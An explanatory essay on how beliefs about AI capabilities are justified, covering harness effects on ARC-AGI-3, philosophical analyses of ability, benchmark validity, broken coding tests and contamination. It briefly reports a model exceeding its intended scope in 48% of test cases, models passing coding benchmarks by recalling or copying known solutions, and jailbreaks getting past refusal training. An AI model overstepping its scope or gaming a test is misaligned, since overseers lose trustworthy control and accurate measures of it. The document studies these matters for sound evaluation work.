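# How beliefs about what AI systems can do are justified

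## What it means to say that an AI system can do something

Governments, companies and researchers act on beliefs about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can and cannot do. A regulator who believes that a system can help an amateur make a pathogen will want to restrict it, and a firm that believes the system can keep accounts may buy it. The evidence for such beliefs comes from tests, statistical models of test results, experiments on the systems' inner workings, trials in workplaces, and forecasts. How far that evidence supports the beliefs is a question for computer science, the theory of psychological testing, and epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief. In each field, the answer depends on what "can" means when applied to a machine.

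Most of the systems in dispute are built around large language models. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which its developers set through training. It takes a stretch of text and returns a score for each fragment that might come next. Most of the rest of what a user encounters comes from the software around the model, which engineers call the harness. The harness makes the model into a working system by supplying prompts, storing notes, connecting tools and retrying after errors.

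### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reports that OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Its tasks are turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Humans can solve every game. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with a human baseline, so 62.7% does not mean that Astra won 62.7% of the games.

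The harnesses differ in what they let the model keep. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories to keep earlier work available. The headline scores also used different reasoning settings, maximum for the 62.7% in the Standard harness and "high" for the 99.9% in the adapter. The gap remains when the settings match. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the adapter on maximum, and 54.8% and 99.9% on high. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the result with reasoning set to "none", where Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

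Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after a change of harness. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and, once the history passed 175,000 characters, dropped the oldest messages too, so Sol had to work out each game afresh at every move. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own later runs with Astra support this finding.

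Press reports widely compared Astra's score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had also printed the comparison, later pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large advance over Sol. Which of Astra's scores shows what it can do depends on the claim being made.

### Four claims and what supports them

"Astra can solve unfamiliar puzzle games" may be a claim about capability, which is what a system would reliably succeed at if it tried, under stated conditions. Capability differs from performance, which is what the system did on a particular occasion or test. To support a claim of capability, a tester needs to show that the system succeeds repeatedly under at least one set of conditions, with some assurance that it does so by doing the task and not through a fluke or a shortcut. The 99.9% score is evidence of this kind.

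A speaker may instead mean that Astra solves such games reliably. The tester then needs a success rate across the full range of tasks and conditions the claim covers, not just a result from one favourable setting. Across reasoning settings, Astra scored from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapter but from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness. That spread matters to a buyer who cannot choose the harness.

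The claim that a system cannot do something covers every set of conditions within reach, including those nobody has tried. Supporting it takes a failed search and a reason to think the search would have found the ability if it existed. The claim is therefore only as well supported as the elicitation behind it, which is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do through prompting, tools or further training.

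What a system can do differs from what it will do in use, which also depends on what users ask for, on the safeguards, and on how the system tends to respond. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. The result shows how Astra behaved in the test, not whether it is able to exceed its scope, and it applies to real use only to the extent that real use resembles the test.

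A person is justified in holding a belief when the evidence supports it well enough to make it reasonable. Such a belief can still be false, and a correct guess is not justified just because it is correct. Warrant is the support that evidence gives to a particular claim, and the same evidence may give a lot of warrant to one claim and none to a closely related one. A defeater is a fact that removes the support that a piece of evidence seemed to give. Sol's low score seemed to warrant the belief that it could not learn its way through a new game, but the harness was found to have erased its reasoning after each move. That fact is a defeater for the inference, even if the belief is true. A projection is an inference from observed cases to cases not yet observed. Nearly every useful belief about capability involves one, because people want to use systems for tasks on which nobody has tested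 them.

### Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis

Since the early twentieth century, philosophers have explained human ability by saying that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to machine learning in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their view, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks and spend much of the paper replacing it with something a tester can check.

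They begin by fixing what counts as success. Suppose the question is whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Somebody has to choose the vases and a rule for marking his answers, and the choice matters, because correct verdicts on vases from another dynasty are evidence only if those vases are similar enough to Ming ones. (Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users take it to measure.)

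Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, meaning its architecture and parameters. Everything else belongs to the background conditions, including the wording of the prompt, the method of choosing the next fragment from the scores, content filters, and the rest of the harness. Kevin's background conditions would include the light in the room and the time he has with each vase. Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary between a model and its background conditions as largely a matter of convention, and suggest counting a feature as part of the model to the extent that testers hold it fixed in all their tests. In their view, very complex scaffolding makes a new model.

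One correct answer isn't enough to show that a model has an ability, because it might be luck. Their extreme case is an imaginary program, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every fragment of text at random. It has some chance of producing any answer a language model gives, yet it has hardly any abilities. So success has to be reliable over a range of questions. A model may also show an ability under one set of background conditions but not another, so the definition has to allow for a search among conditions. This leads to what they take to be the field's working definition: a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions.

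They still find this too generous. Kevin might have memorised the right answers for these very vases, or he might be sorting them by wear, and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. When a user wants the sum of 23 and 34, a model might correctly answer 57 without adding the numbers, because the user has just told it to answer 57 to everything.

Hence the conditional. In the full definition, a model M can do X if there is some set of background conditions B in which the following holds reliably across questions:

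If M tries to do X, then M succeeds in doing X.

A model M tries to do X when "M is doing X" explains its output better than the rival hypotheses do. A good explanation predicts what would happen if things were different, so a tester can check this one by changing the input. The output should change if the change to the input matters to the task, and stay the same otherwise. A model that is adding will give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, but the same answer when a plus sign becomes the word "plus". A model instructed to say 57 will say 57 whether the sum contains 23 or 24. Trying in this thin sense requires no will or intention, and a model can try to add and still get the sum wrong.

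The test procedure follows from the definition. The tester writes many questions, runs the model on them under several sets of background conditions, discards every output that fails the check for trying, and calculates the success rate among the rest. If that rate is high enough under any one set of conditions, the model has the capability. The required rate depends on the capability. For hate speech, a single situation in which the model produces it may be cause for concern. A tester who cares only about a particular product holds fixed whatever its users cannot change, such as the company's filters, and varies the rest. This tests for a narrower, "deployment-specific" ability.

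Discarding outputs can make a model look more reliable than it is. A model that is bad at addition may give one answer to a sum written in digits and another to the same sum written in words. The check then classes the model as not trying, and the tester discards its errors. Harding and Sharadin partly address this problem by making the verdict on reliability depend on how many outputs the tester has discarded, and by warning against claims about models that try on only a narrow range of questions. They also concede that behaviour alone does not settle which explanation is best, and that settling it may require examining the computation inside the model.

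### Masks, luck and missing attempts

Philosophers have long raised counterexamples to the conditional analysis of human ability. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, call its simple version "almost uncontroversially false", and anyone who borrows from the analysis to explain machine capability has to answer the same counterexamples.

A crystal glass filled with styrofoam packing is still fragile, even though it would not break if struck. Philosophers say that the packing masks the glass's disposition to break. Abilities can be masked too. A person who can hold a handstand may be unable to do so on a rocking boat, but she has not lost the ability. The simple conditional, that she would succeed if she tried, fails here because she would fall over. Harding and Sharadin avoid this problem by requiring success in only some set of background conditions. In their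 example, a product with a perfect content filter cannot produce the harmful text, but the model behind the filter keeps its general ability to do so.

The Standard harness looks like a mask in this sense. It is harder to say which changes to a harness count as removing a mask, because some changes, such as putting the answers in the prompt, would raise the score without removing one. Harding and Sharadin's trying clause excludes such cases, because a model that copies an answer from its prompt is not doing the task. The adapter seems to pass this test, since what it gives back to Astra is Astra's own earlier work. A third harness, PRO-LONG, is a less clear case, because it let Astra write and run code, and Astra built parsers, planners and search programs for each game. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

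Training raises a harder version of the same worry. Vetter and Jaster mention a dead electrical wire with a device that would switch it on if someone touched it. The wire is still dead, even though it would conduct if touched. Similarly, a tester who trains a model a little to bring out a hidden ability may create that ability instead. Harding and Sharadin answer that the amount of training matters. If it takes very little computation compared with the original training, the result is indirect evidence that the ability was already there.

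A system can also succeed by luck. Anyone who has rolled a six with a fair die was, in a sense, able to roll a six. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) separates such "simple" ability from "intentional" ability, which requires some control over the outcome. In machine learning, lucky success usually comes from a shortcut. Harding and Sharadin cite McCoy and colleagues, who studied BERT, an early language model that scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from others. BERT relied largely on crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and did worse on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer. Harding and Sharadin also cite Kıcıman and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard set of cause-and-effect questions.

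Either score might be perfectly repeatable without showing the ability. The trying clause handles both cases, provided the tester can find inputs on which the shortcut gives a different answer from doing the real task. If such inputs never occur where people use the system, the difference doesn't matter there, just as Kevin's reliance on memory wouldn't matter at an auction house that sold only vases he had memorised.

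Someone can have an ability without exercising it reliably. Usain Bolt has the ability to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, as Vetter and Jaster observe, but he almost always fails when he tries. An artist may produce only one innovative work in a lifetime. The same can be true of AI systems. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and it would be odd to demand that it do so reliably before granting that it could. The best reply is that reliability matters because it helps rule out luck, so one success is enough when luck could hardly have produced the result. Harding and Sharadin's definition would need to be amended to allow for this. A single success also supports only a narrow claim, since a model that has proved one theorem may be unable to prove the next.

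The hardest cases concern attempts that never happen. A person with a severe phobia cannot touch a spider, yet she would touch it if she tried, because she would try only if she were free of the phobia. The simple conditional is therefore true of someone who lacks the ability. Language models are a close parallel. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use human preferences between outputs to train a model further, and the model then refuses requests for hate speech under ordinary prompts but complies under "jailbreak" prompts. Harding and Sharadin argue that for most capabilities this training leaves the capability in place and makes the model try less often. They point out that it updates the parameters very few times compared with the earlier training, that the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's outputs, and that further training easily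 undoes it. They also distinguish prompts that affect whether the model tries from prompts that affect whether it succeeds. Worked examples help to get the model to try the right task, while a prompt for step-by-step reasoning raises the chance of success once it tries.

Harding and Sharadin admit that if the training worked perfectly and no prompt could make the model try, the ability would seem to be gone, yet their conditional might still be true. As a fallback, they cite an amendment by Mandelkern and colleagues, on which an agent can do X if some action is practically available to it and it would do X if it tried that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "practically available" is already a notion of ability, so the analysis is incomplete. Nobody has an answer to this objection for people, but for language models we can say that an action is available to the degree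 that the model assigns probability to outputs that would carry it out. Availability can then be measured, though it comes in degrees and varies with the input.

A coma might destroy the mechanism by which a patient raises her arm, or it might leave the mechanism intact and block the attempt. Vetter and Jaster, who take this distinction from the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin, think that an intact mechanism is not enough for ability in one important sense, because the agent must also be able to set it going. A language model trained perfectly to refuse a task may still have the mechanism for doing it. A thief who copies the parameters, or a customer with permission to train the model further, can then set that mechanism going, even if the developer's training prevents the model from doing so itself. Anyone concerned about misuse should therefore worry about whether the mechanism is present, and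 a record of unbroken refusal is weak evidence about that.

Some philosophers would object to this vocabulary because they reserve "ability" for agents. Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities*, avoid the issue by defining a capability as a disposition that someone has an interest in seeing realised, which covers cars, medicines and army units as well as people. Such a capability may go unrealised, it comes in degrees, and its bearer can gain or lose it only by changing physically. Changing the harness does not alter Astra's parameters, so by this criterion the model had the same capabilities on both runs, while the combined systems of model and harness had different ones. The definition alone does not distinguish a real exercise of a capability from a lucky imitation, so a tester still needs something like the check for trying.

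### Competence and performance

Many of these cases involve the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Competence is the underlying ability, which stays the same across situations. Performance is the behaviour on a given occasion, and it varies with attention, lighting, instructions and much else that has little to do with the ability. For example, a good golfer who misses an easy putt has performed badly but is no less competent.

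The distinction affects how testers should compare models. Harding and Sharadin argue that giving every model the same prompts in the same harness can be unfair, because those conditions may hamper one model more than another, and the ranking then reflects the hindrance as well as ability. They propose that testers look for the best conditions for each model and use the trying clause to exclude rigged ones.

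ARC Prize gives two reasons for its Standard harness. The harness allows comparison across companies, and the foundation expects a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. If keeping good notes is part of the ability being tested, a harness that preserves everything removes some of the difficulty. The two scores may then measure different abilities. The 99.9% score justifies the claim that Astra can work out unfamiliar games of this kind when it retains its reasoning, and the 62.7% score shows how far it falls short when it has only its notes.

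Some recent work tries to get at competence by experiment. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) deals with multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and starts from the fact that many tasks have prerequisites. To say which of two bars in a chart is taller, for instance, a model must first find the bars. The experimenter puts the prerequisites into a chosen state a and measures success at the task X:

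Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(prerequisites = a))

Here "do" means that the experimenter sets the state rather than just observing it. She measures what the paper calls natural capability by leaving the prerequisites alone, intrinsic capability by making them correct, and resilience by making them false. A model with low natural and high intrinsic capability can do the task itself but goes wrong at an earlier step. The method depends on a complete list of prerequisites, because any that the experimenter overlooks will still lower the score.

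*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) instead defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. It treats one failed item as an observation, not yet a diagnosis, because the model may have failed by chance, the wording may be ambiguous, or the marking software may have misread the answer. That caution is good advice, but the definition loses much of the distinction between competence and performance. A model that refuses every request of a certain kind, or whose harness wipes its reasoning after every move, shows a very stable pattern of failure even if it is able to do the tasks.

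### What a success shows and a failure does not

People are quick to see minds in machines, as they did with ELIZA, an early program that imitated a therapist. Some critics therefore hold that even successful behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless the system has some theoretical feature that makes the ability plausible, such as a connection between its words and things in the world. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, states this rule in terms of probability and argues that it has an absurd consequence.

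Before a test, confidence that a system has an ability must equal the average of confidence after a success and confidence after a failure, weighted by their probabilities. So if a failure would lower confidence, a success must raise it. A crude version on which failures lower confidence but successes never raise it is therefore inconsistent.

The careful version takes a little more work. Let H stand for the ability, T for the theoretical feature and E for success on the test, and suppose that nothing has the ability without the feature. Then

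P(H | E) = P(H | E, T) × P(T | E)

and the same equation holds with failure in place of E. According to the rule, behaviour on its own is no evidence, so P(H | E) must be the same as P(H | not E). Once T is known to be present, success does count, so P(H | E, T) is greater than P(H | not E, T). Both can be true only if P(T | E) is smaller than P(T | not E). Failing the test would then be a sign that the system has the special feature. Rushing concludes that testers should drop the rule and revise their causal theories of cognition in the light of what the systems do.

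A success is usually stronger evidence than a failure, because a system without the ability would rarely succeed, while a system with it may often fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a system without the ability would pass a task once in a hundred attempts, and a system with it would pass 60 times in a hundred in a mediocre harness. Someone who starts at even odds should become about 98% confident of the ability after one success, but should only drop to about 29% after one failure. More failures in the same harness may add little evidence, since whatever hid the ability the first time will probably hide it again. Failures under different prompts, with other tools and after further training add more.

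A success shows that a model can do a task only if the model tried the task, neither its prompt nor its training data contained the answer, and luck is not a serious explanation. Even then, it shows the ability only under the conditions of the test. For example, the games in ARC-AGI-3 have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. ARC Prize states that they do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

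Failure is much weaker evidence than success about what a model can do. A model can do X if it succeeds under at least one set of conditions, so showing that it cannot do X means ruling out all of them, and testers only ever try a few. For example, no frontier model on the public leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first of one ARC-AGI-3 game. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same game in a harness that retained the model's reasoning, and it solved all six levels.

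## What benchmark scores show

A benchmark score combines many successes and failures into one number. People read that number as a measure of something broader than the tasks, such as reasoning or programming skill. A benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports that reading. Psychologists developed formal methods for assessing construct validity because they wanted to test for things that can't be observed directly, such as personality, and language model researchers have borrowed those methods.

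### The parts of construct validity

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates what GSM8K is meant to measure (multi-step mathematical reasoning) from the task (giving short answers to the problems) and the scoring rule, which accepts an answer only if it exactly matches the stored one. Suppose a company compares models by their GSM8K scores to choose one to tutor children in mathematics.

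Content validity is the degree to which a test's items cover all the important aspects of the ability it is meant to measure. Arithmetic word problems cover much of the mathematics a young pupil has to do, but much less of mathematical reasoning in general, which includes proof.

A test has convergent validity when its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability. If the company gave its candidates a second set of word problems and the best and worst changed places, it would have reason to doubt at least one of the tests.

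Discriminant validity requires the results to agree less with tests of different abilities than with tests of the same ability. The paper that introduced GSM8K notes that part of the problems' difficulty is reading comprehension. The problems also require calculation, so the paper's own model used a calculator. If GSM8K ranked the candidates exactly as a reading test did, the company couldn't tell whether the top model was good at reasoning or at reading.

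Predictive validity is the degree to which scores predict later performance, including outside the test. To show it here, the company would need to find that models with higher scores go on to be better tutors. They might not, because a model could solve every problem but explain the solutions badly.

A benchmark can have one of these properties and lack another. For instance, two tests may agree closely because they share a flaw. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily users can overlook such gaps. Its search tool takes a description of a use and finds relevant items in more than 20 collections of benchmarks. The tool found far fewer items for "programming in Go" than for "programming in Python", so a high score for "programming" may mostly measure performance in Python. On questions about Hinduism, models that ranked at the top on multiple-choice items ranked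 near the bottom on items that asked them to complete a passage.

### What designers report about their benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark developers deal with these matters. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both a benchmark and a language model. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then checked those by hand, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each.

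About one article in five (21.8%) did not define what its benchmark measured. Among those that did, 47.8% used a contested definition, as benchmarks of "harmlessness" tend to do.

The items in a benchmark are a sample of the items its designers could have used. Designers used only readily available data in 12.3% of cases, and drew any items at random from a defined range of tasks in just 17.1%. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk of an unrepresentative sample with the AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on the AIME won't predict how well it handles large numbers.

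Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. To see why this matters, suppose that one model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly and another answers 83%. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.83 × 0.17 / 200) ≈ 0.039

or 3.9 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the models. The result gives little reason to think that the second model is better.

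Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate because the reviewers agreed only moderately. When two people coded the same 46 articles, their agreement after correction for chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It records what designers wrote, which is weak evidence of how well their benchmarks work, since a designer may build a good test and never argue for its validity.

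### Whether tests of the same concept agree

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. Seventeen covered four capability concepts, including reasoning and knowledge. The other 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests.

Desai and colleagues calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. A valid benchmark should correlate strongly with others that measure the same concept and less strongly with the rest. The researchers dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose rankings seemed to depend on the prompt's format, which left 48.

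The capability benchmarks ranked models similarly whether or not they were meant to measure the same concept. Reasoning benchmarks ranked models about as similarly to knowledge benchmarks as to other reasoning benchmarks, and summarisation was the only exception. Desai and colleagues confirmed this using the answers to individual questions. They tested whether a statistical model predicted the answers on two benchmarks better with a separate hidden ability for each benchmark than with one shared by both. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate abilities improved prediction by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks.

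The correlation between reasoning and knowledge scores doesn't prove that the two are a single ability. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with reading skill, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Newer and larger models may likewise be better at nearly everything, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for any such general factor. Their result does undermine the common practice of treating a model's rank on a reasoning benchmark as a measure of its reasoning in particular, because the model would currently get much the same rank on a knowledge benchmark.

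The safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Model rankings on two tests of bias, or on two tests of refusal, often had a correlation near or below zero. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the tests are badly made, since "bias" may cover several things that need not go together. But a developer who reports a good score on one of them gives little evidence about the others. The method did clearly distinguish refusing harmful requests from refusing harmless ones. Models that do more of the first also tend to do more of the second, and the benchmarks for these two tendencies needed separate hidden abilities more than those for any other pair of concepts.

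Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from their format. Desai and colleagues compared three formats: multiple choice, free answers that a program checks for an exact match, and free answers that another language model grades. In a regression on pairs of benchmarks, having the same format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as testing the same concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers divided the benchmarks only by whether a language model graded the answers, the effect of the concept disappeared.

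Their most practical finding concerns BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. The correlation between model rankings by BBQ accuracy and rankings on reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than the correlation with rankings on other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so an apparent fall in bias from one release to the next may just be better reasoning.

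### One general ability or several

Many leaderboards now include "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examines whether these measure anything that other benchmarks don't, and two tests gave conflicting results. The data come from a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026 and cover 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks studied. Four of the benchmarks are economic, with tasks such as professional assignments and multi-step banking work. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and the thresholds for passing them before the analysis, and reports both the failures and the successes.

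The structural test uses factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden dimensions that would explain why scores rise and fall together. Zhu puts the twelve benchmarks on a common scale, so that each contributes one unit of variation. The strongest dimension accounts for 9.53 of the twelve units and the next for only 0.91. In random data of the same size, a second dimension can reach 1.57 by chance, so Zhu's rule keeps only the first.

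Release date explains about half of the variation in that dominant dimension. Zhu subtracted this trend and repeated the analysis to see whether the economic benchmarks would then separate from the academic tests. The rule again kept one dimension, so by the structural test the economic benchmarks don't form a group of their own.

For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted the models' scores on it from the other eleven benchmarks. One set of predictions used only a model's average score, and another used three factors, which preserve some of the pattern in its scores. The average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The gain is small, but its confidence interval excludes zero. It appears with the linear methods that fitted best but reverses with methods based on decision trees.

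The tests give different results because they require different amounts of evidence. If two models have the same average score, but one is better at long jobs with tools and the other is better at exam questions, the average predicts the same score for both on a hidden economic benchmark, while the three factors can predict different scores. Such differences may account for too little of the total variation to count as a second dimension but still improve predictions. The sample size also matters, because 96 configurations are few for detecting a weak dimension but enough for detecting a small gain in accuracy.

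So one overall score misses some information, but that information may not be specific to economic work, because the three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the four economic ones. Whenever Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors. Hiding all four together would have been a stricter test. Zhu also used benchmark scores only to predict other benchmark scores, so the results don't show whether a high score on simulated professional tasks predicts good work for a real client.

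### Faulty items

Statistical analyses of this kind assume that the marking is right. Two audits of coding benchmarks show how badly that assumption can fail.

SWE-bench takes its problems from real software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, in which at least six experienced engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs.

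They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests require details that a correct repair doesn't need. For example, one test requires a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so it rejects valid repairs that lack it. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things that aren't in the description. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that repaired three faults. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

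The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, so it can't be extended to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If nobody could pass these without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Most of the gap between their scores and 100% would then come from the benchmark's faults. OpenAI audited only problems that a model had failed, so it was likely to find tests that are too strict and miss tests that are too lenient.

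OpenAI at first recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Of these, AI agents working with a human researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of all public tasks), while teams of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

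The best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, because its pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks and only 531 are sound, even by the lower count of broken tasks. Lenient tests may explain some of these passes. The engineers found that weak tests, which an incomplete repair can pass, were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. A model can also guess an unstated requirement correctly or get the answer from somewhere else. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

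A faulty item can therefore push a score in either direction, and you can't tell which from the total. OpenAI also has an interest in finding a test unfair, because that makes its models' failures look less serious, but its published examples are specific enough for others to check.

### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. The model may then succeed by remembering, so a high score no longer justifies the conclusion that it can solve new problems of the same kind.

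Testers can look for contamination by trying to get a model to reproduce the test. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 turns to vary its approach. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them to the other models, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

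A model that can recite a test item must have seen it before, but it may not have used that memory when it took the test. OpenAI has more direct evidence that GPT-5.2 used its memory, from 31 problems that the model solved and the company had classed as almost impossible. One of them requires a setting called `edit_only` that the problem description doesn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the setting was added in about version 4.1 of the software and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

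Another way to check for contamination is to write new items of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Bean and colleagues cite such a comparison for GSM8K, in which models did significantly worse on the new questions, and they think contamination is the likely reason. This inference depends on the two sets being equally difficult, since harder questions would also lower scores. For future benchmarks, Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items secret from the start and adding a canary string, a distinctive sequence of characters that lets developers filter the benchmark out of their training data. If a model can reproduce the string, the filtering has failed.

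Even without a leak, developers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark, and over the years their methods come to suit that benchmark in particular. Bean and colleagues regard this as contamination in effect. New questions in the same style may not expose it, because the techniques suit the style as well as the original questions.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the maximum, so it no longer distinguishes between them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

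A score near the ceiling is still evidence that a model can do the tasks, if the items are sound and uncontaminated. It is also a useful check on later versions, since a sudden drop would show that something had gone wrong. But it can't show how much further the model's ability extends, just as a test of simple addition won't distinguish an accountant from a mathematician.

Transcripts of how a model reached its correct answers may help with this. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests the idea on past models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, the researchers took the questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly and treated them as a saturated benchmark. They tried to predict how new models would do on the harder questions, using only the transcripts of the new models' correct answers to the easy ones.

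The best method had a language model compare transcripts in pairs and judge which showed more ability. Its average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones. Three other methods, including one that scored transcripts singly, did not reliably beat the baseline. Much of the information was in the models' written reasoning. When the researchers removed it, the error in coding rose from 0.18 to 0.62.

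But that baseline is easy to beat because new models are usually better than old ones. A forecaster who just added the typical half-year's improvement would probably have beaten it too. The advantage of pairwise comparison was also statistically clear only in coding and cybersecurity. In early 2025, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared, the method badly underestimated the mathematical ability of all five in the study. Its average squared error for them was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three models of the older type. A regulator would most need accurate forecasts during a jump in ability like this one.

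### Ranking without a theory of ability

Many people who work with benchmarks could reply that they never needed a theory of ability. An engineer choosing between two models wants to know which will do the job better. A benchmark that ranks them correctly is enough for that, even if no one can say what it measures.

In Zhu's data, a plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores on an economic benchmark. Rankings also survive some serious flaws in the benchmarks. Zhu describes a price index for AI services that relies on benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks with suspected contamination left the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. The contamination therefore matters for measuring how fast the value of these systems was improving, even though it barely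 affects their ranking.

The reply is weaker when the job differs from the test. An engineer who picks a model from a leaderboard is generalizing from the benchmark's items to her own tasks. The reversal that Diddee and colleagues found between two sets of questions on Hinduism shows how this can go wrong. The engineer can guard against such errors without a theory by trying the leading models on a sample of her own work, which is a check of predictive validity.

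For safety concepts such as bias, benchmarks often rank models differently, so a ranking is useful only after someone decides which kind of bias matters. Other decisions don't depend on rank. A regulator may need to know whether a system could help an amateur make a pathogen. She can't infer this from the system's rank, because the tenth model on a later list may be able to help even if the best model on an earlier list couldn't. She also can't safely try the systems on the real task, so she has to rely on an argument that the test items require the same abilities as that task.

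## Statistical models that infer ability from scores

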